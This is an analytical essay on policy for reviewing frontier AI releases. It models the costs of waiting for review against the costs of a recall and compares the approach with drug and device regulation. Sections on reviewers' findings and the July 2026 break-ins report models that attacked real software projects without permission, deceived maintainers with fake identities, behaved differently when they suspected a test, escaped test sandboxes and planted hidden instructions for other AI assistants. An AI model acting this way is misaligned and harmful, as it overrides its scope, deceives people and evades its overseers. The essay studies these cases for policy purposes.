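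Consumer and AI safety groups are more worried about who writes the standards. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. Whether companies support these demands is a better test of their motives than whether they support regulation in general, because these are the parts of a law where their interests and the public's are most likely to differ.

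### The launches each design rewards

Under China's system, a company benefits from delaying its public launch while continuing its other business. The developer can sell to companies or publish the weights while its public chatbot is being assessed. Once a model has completed the filing, the developer can use it in many products, each of which needs only local registration. A foreign company can save time by building on a Chinese model, although Apple still had to complete its own filing. The system does not favour the partner-only launches that Anthropic and OpenAI used for defenders, because the assessment does not measure hacking ability and giving a few banks early access would not help a chatbot pass.

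In the EU, a developer does best to launch once it is ready and its documents are in order. The rules apply as soon as a company supplies a model commercially in the EU, even to a few partners. Starting with a few partners could still help the developer find a dangerous flaw before millions of people depend on the model. A company with doubts about its documents has an incentive to launch elsewhere first. Publishing the weights is the riskiest choice for a model that might later prove dangerous, because the developer could not fully recall it.

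Of the American bills, Warner's would favor developers that finish their models early. A developer that gave the NSA a nearly complete model while still running its own tests might lose no time, but one that kept changing the model until the last day would have to wait three weeks or argue that the changes were too small to matter. Early contact with the testers would be even more valuable under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, because it sets no fixed date after which the developer could go ahead with the release.

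The shutdown bills would favour closed models and staged releases. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can obey an emergency order, and one that starts with a few customers has a better chance of noticing a problem before officials do. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would let officials block a model only for extreme dangers and subject to a judge's decision. Once the independent evaluation was complete, a developer would have much less reason to seek officials' agreement before a general release, or to let them choose its first customers.

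## Why a developer asks first: the costs of waiting and of recall

By September 2026 OpenAI had submitted its newest flagship model for government review, and Anthropic had promised officials early access to its own, although no US law required either step. Both companies had several reasons, including safety, and the events of June added a commercial one. A developer that asks first will lose some sales while it waits, but one that launches without asking risks a recall, which may cost much more.

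### A simplified model

The comparison is easier if every loss is in the same unit. Let one day of normal value be what the developer would earn from the new model on an ordinary day after general release. The simplified model then needs six quantities:

- w is the number of days that asking adds before general release.
- s is the share of normal value that the developer earns from partners during those days.
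- R is the length of a recall in days.
- k is the one-off loss from a recall, such as refunds and customers who never return, in days of normal value.
- p is the chance of a recall if the developer launches without asking.
- q is the chance of a recall if the developer asks first.

A developer that asks loses w(1 − s) days of value while it waits, and it still faces an average loss of q(R + k) from a later recall. If it doesn't ask, its average loss is p(R + k). Asking therefore pays when

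(p − q)(R + k) > w(1 − s).

The left side is the amount by which asking reduces the expected cost of a recall. The right side is the cost of waiting.

In the two June cases, OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, so w = 13, and Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for about 18 days, so R = 18. Suppose partners bring in nothing, a recall does no lasting damage and asking removes all the risk, so s, k and q are zero. Asking is then worthwhile only if 18p is greater than 13, so p, the chance of a recall, must exceed 72%, and few developers would be that sure of one.

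If a recall also costs 40 days of normal value in lost trust and broken contracts, the total loss rises to 58 days and the threshold for p falls to 22%. If partners also bring in a quarter of normal value during the wait, waiting costs 9.75 days instead of 13, and the threshold falls to 17%.

The table starts from that last case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Asking pays if p exceeds |
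|---|---|
| None (w = 13, s = 0.25, R = 18, k = 40, q = 0) | 17% |
| A recall does no lasting damage (k = 0) | 54% |
| A recall does twice the lasting damage (k = 80) | 10% |
| The recall lasts 40 days | 12% |
| The wait lasts 30 days | 39% |
| The wait lasts 3 days | 4% |
| Partners bring in half of normal value | 11% |
| A 5% chance of recall remains after asking | 22% |

A 40-day recall may be closer to what people feared at the time. On 18 June the forecasting company FutureSearch put the median date for Fable 5's return at 22 July, 40 days after the order, with a range that ran to the end of January 2027 (*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast*, 2026). By 23 June it had moved the median to 9 July. OpenAI accepted its limited preview at about that time, without knowing that Anthropic's recall would end within a week.

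Still, the lasting loss matters more than the lost days. A 13-day wait is close enough in length to an 18-day recall that, counting only days, a developer should usually risk the recall. The case for asking at a modest p therefore depends on k, and its value of 40 is an assumption.

### How large the lasting loss might be

By a rough calculation, 40 days of Fable 5 sales would be worth about $800 million to Anthropic. Hammond (2026), in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, puts the company's annualised revenue in July at $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* finds that Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of what the payments company's business customers spent on Anthropic's models. If that share held for all customers, Fable 5 would bring in about $20 million a day.

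That is just over 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. A recall could therefore reach k = 40 by making customers slightly more reluctant to buy any of the company's products. Growth from other causes could easily hide a loss this small in the company's total revenue.

Anthropic's overall figures show that the recall was not a disaster for its business. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a Wall Street Journal report from before the recall that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion in revenue for the June quarter. Fortune (2026) reports a preliminary result of more than $11.5 billion, even though Fable 5 was offline for the last 18 days of the quarter. Hammond writes that revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the government's limits on Fable, and has since rebounded. According to Ramp, the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points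 in July to 43.5%, so customers did not leave in large numbers.

Fable 5 itself sold less well. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's closest equivalent, accounted for 23% of what Ramp's customers spent on OpenAI models, about twice Fable's share of their spending on Anthropic's models. Distrust of a model that had already become unavailable once could explain some of the difference. But analysts and investors told Hammond that price was the main reason and political uncertainty had become secondary. Fable cost twice as much as Sol, and Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 overtook it soon after launching in late July.

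The lost days may also have cost Anthropic less than ordinary days would have. Anthropic had included Fable 5 in its subscriptions at no extra charge until 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, so for about ten of the 18 days it lost extra revenue mainly from customers who paid by the token. But Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch* says that people who had upgraded since 9 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled by about 20 June, though a culture magazine is a weak source on this.

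Most of the evidence about trust is what people said. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* quotes Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, complaining that a technology customers had paid for was "revoked inside ninety minutes". He did not say his company would stop buying American models.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warns that restrictions like those of June could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm" among customers and investors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warns that customers could delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, though this second warning is about the Pentagon dispute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A customer worried about a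 recall could ask for the same protections, but companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither warning is strong evidence of how large the loss would be.

The threat to Anthropic's listing may have mattered more than lost sales. Four days after the recall, Fortune (2026) described the government's willingness to switch off Anthropic's flagship overnight as a risk for investors. FutureSearch left its revenue forecast for May 2027 at $93 billion and barely changed its median valuation. But it cut the low end of its valuation range from $750 billion to $627 billion, and its estimate of the chance of a listing by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. After the Commerce Department lifted the controls, FutureSearch raised the low end to about $720 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the date FutureSearch had thought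 most likely.

These are one forecaster's estimates, but they suggest that the main danger was a small chance of a very large loss. In the model, k is an average over all possible outcomes. If nine recalls in ten lose 10 days of normal value and the tenth loses 310, the average is 40 days. A developer could therefore be right to fear the next recall even though Anthropic recovered quickly.

### Why partners come first

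A partner-only launch improves several of these numbers, most obviously s, because the developer earns some revenue from partners while it waits. Nobody has published what any of the 2026 previews earned, but spending on AI is very uneven. In July the top 1% of businesses on Ramp spent a median of $7,400 per employee, while the median business spent $11.95. A few heavy users can therefore account for a much larger share of revenue than of customers. Even so, 25% is probably too high for the 20 or so companies in the GPT-5.6 preview, since Anthropic alone had about 6,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year.

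The partner stage also gives officials time to object before the public has the model. If they find a problem then, the developer still has to postpone general release, so the number of days lost may be about the same. But the partner stage lowers k, because a company that has never had the model has not built a product on it, and the developer can explain the problem to 20 partners individually instead of sending a notice to everyone.

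This protection has limits. Only partners could use Mythos 5, but the Commerce Department still recalled it together with Fable 5. The department let some partners use it again on 26 June, while Fable's customers had to wait until 1 July. Having a list of known users probably helped to shorten the recall.

Officials can also change s, the share of normal value that partners bring in, if partner lists need their approval, as Constantin relayed from CNBC's unnamed sources. If officials cut a list so that s falls from 25% to 10%, the threshold for asking rises from 17% to 20%. A government that wants developers to ask therefore has some reason to approve a generous list.

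### Rivals and Kimi K3

The model treats every day as equally valuable, but early days are worth more if a rival is about to launch something better. The top model on Epoch AI's index of model capability, which combines many tests, has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A 13-day wait would use up more than a quarter of a seven-week lead, and a full 30-day review would use up about three fifths.

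The index is only a rough guide to sales. It scores Fable 5 at 161.0 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, well within the margin of error, although Ramp called Fable the best model ever to reach the market. Rivals also increase the loss from a recall, because a recall, like a wait, takes days from the developer's lead. But competition does not necessarily change the lasting loss, k. If competition doubled the value of every early day and left k at 40, the threshold would rise from 17% to about 26%.

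The decision also depends on whether rivals have to wait. OpenAI's preview began while Fable 5 was offline, so for the first five days Anthropic's best public model was not competing with it. Fable was then on sale for eight days before GPT-5.6's general release. Those eight days probably cost OpenAI a lot of revenue. According to Hammond, by late August its annualised revenue had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, and the new model was a large part of the reason. A developer loses much less if every rival faces the same wait, so Anthropic has a commercial reason as well as a safety one to want rules "applied equally across frontier model developers."

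American rules cannot impose that wait on Chinese companies. In mid-July Moonshot AI of Beijing released Kimi K3, which reached the top of coding leaderboards within a day. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the recall of Fable 5, said K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned against regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). American technology shares fell. Anthropic similarly argues in its prospectus that tighter Western rules could let rivals in less regulated places grow faster, according to Zhou (2026) in *The China Clause*.

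Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, agreed in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China was closing the gap but denied that too much regulation was the cause. The dates support him. Moonshot released K3 only about a week after OpenAI's preview ended, and delaying the sale of a finished American model by 13 days could hardly have helped a Chinese company train a better one. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and always by at least four. The best open-weight models from any country have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026. A two-week review is short compared with either gap, as long as the developer keeps working on its next model during it.

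Business customers have not left for open models in large numbers either. Kharazian found in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that only 6.4% of businesses that pay for AI use the platforms that offer open models. That figure overstates the use of open models, because the platforms also sell access to closed ones.

Launching quickly may also make it easier for competitors to copy a model. The White House accused Moonshot of creating K3 by distilling Fable, or training on its answers, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to its own design changes. Customers had had access to Fable for less than three weeks in total before K3 appeared, so the accusation would be easier to assess if the government explained when the copying happened. If the accusation is true, a partner-only launch has another advantage, because a competitor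 cannot easily collect answers from a model that only vetted companies can use.

By late November the pressure from China had eased somewhat. Unnamed people told Reuters that better defences against distillation had slowed both Moonshot and its rival Z.ai, and that new American limits on overseas computing could delay the next Kimi model until about mid-2027 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). An American developer that waits two weeks for officials runs less risk from China if the next big Chinese release is six months away.

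### Bargaining with the same officials

A developer expects to deal with the same officials at its next launch, and they may remember how it behaved at this one. If a company saves 13 days by not asking first, and officials then take ten days longer over each of its next three models, it loses a net 17 days, even if no model is recalled.

OpenAI releases flagship models often enough for this to matter. It released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, followed by GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and had released GPT-6 Astra by September. But a company that always agrees may teach officials that their requests are no burden. Sam Altman seems to have had this in mind when he accepted the GPT-5.6 preview. In the staff memo quoted by Axios, he wrote that OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model".

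The inequality also gives the longest wait a developer should accept, which is (p − q)(R + k) divided by (1 − s). If the developer puts p at 30% and q at 5%, and the other numbers stay the same, the limit is about 19 days. The developer would therefore agree to wait 13 days, but if officials asked for 30, it would do better to risk releasing the model without waiting.

The government can therefore get more developers to ask by raising their estimates of p, and vague criteria can do that. Suppose officials would recall two out of ten models. If the government published its criteria, the developers of those two would ask and the other eight would launch without asking. If it kept the criteria secret and the developers could not tell the models apart, each would face a 20% chance of recall. That is above the 17% threshold, so all ten would ask. The threat of recall would let the government review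 all ten models, even though it would have recalled only two.

Vague criteria can also fail to get developers to ask first. If officials would recall only one model in ten and developers couldn't tell which, each would see a 10% chance of recall and none would ask, including the developer of the dangerous model. Vagueness also makes it harder for a cooperative company to know what would satisfy officials, which raises q and makes asking less worthwhile.

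Developers did face this kind of uncertainty. At the end of July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described weeks of doubt about what counted as a frontier model and whether the review was really voluntary. No public evidence shows that officials created the doubt on purpose. They were still writing the framework, and there are security reasons to keep the tests secret. But officials gained from the doubt whatever its cause, so they have less reason to end it.

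The least certain number is q. Someone may discover a serious jailbreak after the review, and the executive order doesn't stop the Commerce Department from acting on it. Officials recalled Fable 5 three days after its release, even though Anthropic had reportedly told them about the launch in advance. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement that followed a "fragile truce". Three months later, the prospectus still warned of further restrictions, even though Anthropic had promised officials early access.

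Even so, asking probably lowers the risk. Jeffrey Kessler, the export control chief, directed his July warning at companies that ignored the review process. He did not promise to spare those that followed it, but he gave developers a reason to believe p is higher than q.

### Checking the model against the launches

Developers who think this way would brief officials earlier. Government testing that overlaps with the developer's own adds little to w, and cutting the wait from 13 days to 3 lowers the threshold from 17% to 4%. OpenAI's early briefings on GPT-5.6 reportedly began before the recall, so they are not evidence of this. Later events fit better, since Anthropic promised expanded early access at the end of June, and most of OpenAI's paying customers waited only days for GPT-6 Astra after the first organisations got it. But OpenAI had paused some of its own work on Astra in August,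 which may have given officials extra time.

Developers should also sell separate versions with stronger safeguards. Most customers don't need help with cyberattacks, so a developer that withholds only the most permissive version can earn nearly as much as it normally would from the model while officials decide who may use the rest. OpenAI has moved in this direction. It held back all three versions of GPT-5.6, but with Astra it was soon holding back only the advanced cyber capabilities.

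Anthropic's launches are weaker evidence for this prediction. It had already split Fable 5 from Mythos 5 for safety reasons before the recall, but this did not protect either model from being recalled. It split Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1 the same way in September, and no recall followed. By then it had also built a new classifier and agreed to limit Mythos to approved American organisations, so the split alone does not explain why there was no recall.

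Weaker models will probably go on sale with less delay, because officials are less likely to recall them. Anthropic seems to have released Claude Sonnet 5 without waiting for approval, and OpenAI offered the smaller GPT-6 models widely from the first day. One exception is GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model that OpenAI held back in June.

The model fits events worst on the afternoon of 12 June, when officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline and the company refused. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing, so k was unusually large, and officials had just told it that they saw a national security threat. Under the model, a short pause looks like the better choice. Anthropic may have thought an order unlikely, since the government had never used export controls in this way. It may also have been thinking about later launches. If a company expects recalls over narrow jailbreaks to stop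 nearly all new AI models, it has a reason to resist the first request. Eighteen days later, Anthropic promised officials early access to its most capable future AI models, as the model would predict for a company that had just raised its estimate of p.

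## Is asking first safer than risking a recall?

When a developer decides whether to wait for review or risk a recall, it counts its own lost sales. But if criminals use the model to attack a hospital, the hospital may lose far more than the developer does. Users who wait two weeks for a better model also lose something that never appears in the developer's accounts. A company can therefore benefit from asking first even if doing so makes no one safer, or from launching without asking even if that leaves others exposed.

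### Rules before harm and liability after it

Economists have long studied a similar choice. A government can make companies meet safety rules before anything goes wrong, or it can let victims sue for damages afterwards and rely on companies to be careful because they fear having to pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide which works better:

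- Who knows more about the danger. If companies do, liability has the advantage, because they can choose precautions that officials would not think of.
- Whether a company could pay for all the harm it might cause. If it could not, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak, and rules work better.
- Whether victims would sue. Rules also work better if victims often would not, for example because they cannot tell who harmed them.
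- Administrative costs. Officials have to apply rules to every company, while courts deal only with cases in which something has gone wrong.

For frontier models, developers' limited ability to pay for harm and the low chance of a lawsuit both favour rules. No developer, even one worth close to a trillion dollars, could compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic. The victims of a cyberattack often don't know who attacked them, let alone which model the attacker used. Knowledge is more evenly divided, since developers understand their own models best but officials know more about foreign hackers and weak points in government networks. Administrative costs matter least because only a few companies release frontier models.

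A recall stops further harm but, unlike liability, compensates nobody. Fear of a recall can make a developer careful, as fear of a lawsuit does, but the size of the penalty bears little relation to the harm. If Fable 5 earned about $20 million a day, an 18-day recall that also did lasting damage worth 40 days of earnings would cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion. That would be a severe penalty for a narrow jailbreak but a light one for an attack that did $50 billion of damage.

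Later work mostly supports combining the two approaches. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, also from 1984, Shavell argues that rules alone fall short because regulators lack perfect information, and liability alone falls short because companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. He concludes that neither is always better than the other, and that using both is generally an improvement.

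Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) reach a similar conclusion from a different problem in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. Under negligence law, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. A company that can't predict where the court will draw the line may take too little care or too much. A minimum rule set beforehand corrects for too little care, and it can be less strict than it would have to be without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) describe part of this result as a conjecture and supply the missing steps.

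*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers harm that money cannot fully repair, such as death or serious injury, when potential victims can also reduce their own risk. It finds that combining liability and regulation can be best here too. Misuse of an AI model fits this description well. Payment cannot make a patient's stolen records private again, and a hospital can lower its risk by installing updates promptly.

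These results are about idealised companies and courts. They give a reason to have some rule before release and some consequence after it, but they can't be used to decide whether a review should take three days or thirty.

### What a wait has to achieve

Let the unit be the benefit that the public gets from a new model on an ordinary day. A review is then worth its delay when

f × c × H > d

where

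- f is the chance that the model has a serious fault,
- c is the share of serious faults that reviewers catch and the developer repairs before release,
- H is the harm avoided by dealing with such a fault before release rather than afterwards, and
- d is the benefit lost by waiting.

Faults that the developer's own staff would have found anyway do not count towards c.

Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault, reviewers catch half of these faults, and the public loses 13 days of benefit while it waits, the length of the GPT-5.6 preview. The review then has a 5% chance of preventing harm, so for the wait to be worthwhile, the harm avoided must exceed 13 ÷ 0.05, or 260 days of benefit. The threshold is this high because in 19 launches out of 20 the public waits and the review prevents nothing.

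If Fable 5's benefit to the public equaled its revenue, 260 days would be worth about $5.2 billion. The real benefit could be higher, since customers usually gain more than they pay, or lower, since they can use an older model while they wait. On the same figures, a fault that would do $1 billion of damage justifies a delay of only two and a half days. That is the level of damage at which Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge suspend a model. A two-week delay makes sense only if reviewers are looking for something much worse, or are more likely to find it than assumed here.

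If government testing overlaps with the developer's own and adds only three days, the harm avoided has to exceed just 60 days of benefit. If the wait is still 13 days but reviewers catch a tenth of faults instead of half, the harm avoided has to exceed 1,300 days of benefit.

H also depends on how soon after release someone finds the fault. Suppose a fault does harm worth ten days of benefit for every day it stays open. If a customer reports it and the developer withdraws the model three days after release, the harm totals 30 days of benefit, and avoiding it justifies a wait of only a day and a half. If the fault stays open for 26 days, the harm reaches 260 days of benefit. A government that helps people report faults quickly, and can act on the reports, therefore has less need to hold models back.

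Quick detection helps much less if the harm comes all at once. A criminal who gets usable instructions for a biological weapon on the first day still has them after the recall. In such cases, H is nearly all of the harm, however fast officials react.

### What reviewers have found

Nobody can measure c directly, because that would require counting the faults that everyone has missed. But the public record contains several discoveries that mattered.

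ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that uses a web browser and other tools on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws in it that could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless, but when it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. CAISI had early access to the product but did this part of the testing on the released version, so the case supports continued government testing more than a wait before launch.

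UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its public release is the most detailed example from 2026. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would attack people without permission. They wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent has to solve a hard cybersecurity exercise, its earlier attempts have failed, and somebody seems to have left its internet connection on by accident. Another AI model simulated the network and the internet, so Astra could not reach any real system.

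In 29% of runs, Astra attempted a complete supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software the target uses. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though the testers ran GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive the volunteers who maintain the software, or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security warnings.

The testers also looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had most often produced this behaviour. Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs, and in 44% it treated an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement as consent. When the testers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Anyone who deploys the model can therefore reduce the behaviour with clearer instructions, but can't rely on them alone to prevent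 it.

The testers had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. The results therefore show what the model might try if its other defences failed, not how often customers should expect attacks.

OpenAI's own tests seem to give the opposite result. In its safety overview, OpenAI concludes that Astra is less prone to break security and safety rules than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings could be correct, because the tests cover different situations, and UK AISI designed its scenarios to resemble attacks that had already happened. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The disagreement is a good argument for a second tester, since someone who read only OpenAI's results would have formed a different view of the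 model.

### What reviewers can miss

A test can mislead if the model recognises it. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that parts of the simulation looked artificial, and sometimes gave this as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of the increase over earlier models. But Astra also called real features fake. For example, it claimed that a 64-character code had only 63 characters and so must be synthetic. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

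A model can also look safer because it recognises a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found no attacks by Claude Opus 5.5 in simulations where earlier Anthropic models often attacked. They think part of the improvement may come from Opus 5.5 suspecting more often that it is being tested. They left Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulations too often for the results to mean much.

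The same study shows why reviewers can't rely on asking a model what it would do. The researchers took a record of Mythos 5 attacking a real software maintainer, rewound it to just before the model submitted malicious code, and edited the model's notes to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but when the researchers let it continue in a simulation, it kept attacking in every run, even after 16 such edits. In 3 of 25 further runs, it attacked even though its notes contained a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK".

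Reviewers can also underestimate a model's skill. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional research company, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike UK AISI's earlier networks, it had no planted route for an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but on 1 December the institute announced that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on every run they completed.

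Customers had been using GPT-6 Astra for three months by then. Other tests had already found a large improvement. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports an average success rate of 59% on a set of long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a test can show only whether a model reaches the level the test measures, and a harder test takes months to build.

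Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons to be cautious about the Zero Energy result. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff defended the network, and one standard Windows protection was off. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. On the other hand, UK AISI thinks that a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results. A median run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so testers who have to finish within days may not give a model enough time to show what it can do.

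Some faults appear only when people use a model for real work. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting more of its staff use it as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute still considers tests before deployment necessary, but argues that developers and governments should rely mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring, an incident plan and repeated authorisation as use continues.

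Fable 5 partly fits this pattern, because Amazon's researchers got past safeguards that Anthropic and others had tested at length before launch. The earlier testers were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, so they may have seen narrower ones and thought them unimportant. If Anthropic is right that the researchers' technique exposed nothing dangerous, the testers did not miss a serious fault.

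### The break-ins of July 2026

The worst known incidents of 2026 happened while developers and their partners were testing models and did not involve customers, so a longer wait before release would not have prevented them.

In July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

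Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It eventually counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic says the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. OpenAI's models also had internet access by mistake in a test run by Irregular, and they hacked a real website with the same name as the exercise's fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

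UK AISI, a government tester, had the same problem when it compared two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants.

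These incidents fall outside any review that officials tie to a release date, for three reasons. First, the agents acted during tests, and some of those tests involved models that no customer had yet used. Second, UK AISI was testing models already available to customers or partners, so their release dates had passed. Third, the testers had usually switched off the classifiers that a reviewer would check before launch, to measure the models' full abilities.

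More testing before release could increase this danger, because each test gives a capable agent a hard target and few restraints. For the public, this risk counts against testing, as do the days lost. Testers can reduce it by cutting the test network off from the internet, watching what agents do and stopping them quickly. UK AISI announced changes to its own test systems in October. A law could also cover internal use directly, as the FRONTIER Act would, instead of applying only once a developer announces a launch.

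### Open-weight rivals and waiting defenders

How much harm a review can prevent also depends on what attackers could use instead. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it trailed the leading American closed models.

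A flaw in a closed model's safeguards matters much less once attackers can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards themselves. If open-weight models keep catching up after four to seven months, that limits both the harm from a flaw that reviewers miss and the benefit of catching one. But four months is long enough for a lot of damage, so weaker open models don't make review pointless. They are a better argument against holding back a weaker model such as GPT-5.6 Luna.

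Defenders can use these months to prepare. A wait of 13 days uses up between 6% and 11% of a lead of four to seven months. If defenders can't use the new model during the wait, they lose time while attackers keep using the tools they already have. The wording of Executive Order 14409 makes this worse because it puts the government's thirty days before trusted partners get access. Officials could avoid most of the loss by testing a model at the same time as the first partners.

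The lost days may matter less than they seem, since fixing flaws often takes longer than finding them. Some open-source maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send them reports more slowly.

Reviewers can also publish what they learn, which can help defenders who never get early access. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to take old systems offline. The American review helps these defenders less because officials don't have to publish their findings.

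### Lessons from medical devices

Officials have reviewed some other kinds of products before sale for decades, and researchers have tried to measure the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows most medical devices onto the market by one of two routes. Premarket approval requires clinical testing and inspections. The easier route, called 510(k) after a section of the law, requires the maker to show that a device is similar to one already on sale.

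Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined how devices recalled from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market, counting only recalls in which the FDA thought the device could cause serious health problems or death. Of 113 such recalls, 71% involved devices cleared through 510(k) and 19% involved devices with premarket approval, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Study on Medical Device Recalls Released*. The findings were used to argue for stricter review. Zuckerman (2011) told a Senate committee that more than three quarters of the high-risk recalls involved devices that had not gone through premarket approval.

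These percentages don't account for how many devices took each route. A manufacturers' trade group objected that most devices go through the easier process and would naturally account for most recalls, the law-firm blog morgandramis (2011) reported. The objection is sound, and the missing number changes the conclusion. Only 1% of devices went through premarket approval, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. If that 1% accounted for 19% of the dangerous recalls, a device with premarket approval was about 23 times as likely as other devices to have a dangerous recall.

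The study also doesn't show that strict review makes devices dangerous, because the FDA reserves premarket approval mainly for products that can kill a patient if they fail, such as heart valves. A fair comparison would need similar devices that took different routes to market, and the study did not have them.

Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* provides a better denominator for the easier route, 48,402 clearances from 1996 to 2009. The 80 or so dangerous 510(k) recalls in the study amount to about one for every 600 clearances. This rate is rough because the two periods differ and some of the recalled devices were older. It suggests that serious recalls were rare under the lighter review, but it doesn't show how many a stricter review would have prevented.

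AI researchers will face the same difficulty. If officials review only the most capable models, most recalled models will probably be ones they reviewed, even if the reviews work well. To measure the effect of the reviews, researchers will have to record which models officials did not review, which faults the reviews caught and which launches they delayed.

In device regulation, a recall can mean correcting a product as well as removing it, as Crosse of the Government Accountability Office told the Senate in 2011. A maker might send hospitals a software repair and leave the device in use. By that definition, Anthropic could have "recalled" Fable 5 by adding its new classifier while customers kept using it. Whether that would have been safe depends on how much damage the jailbreak could have done in the roughly two weeks the repair took.

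### Lessons from new drugs

Drug approval offers better evidence on the drawbacks of review. Until 1962 an American company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object to its safety within a set time, normally 60 days. Congress then required companies to prove that a new drug worked and to wait for FDA approval. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the effect of this change in a 1973 article, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*.

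Peltzman used the years before the law to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it, and compared that estimate with what happened. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed essentially all of the decline to the law. He estimated that consumers lost the equivalent of 5% to 10% of their drug spending, because the loss of useful medicines outweighed the money they saved on useless ones.

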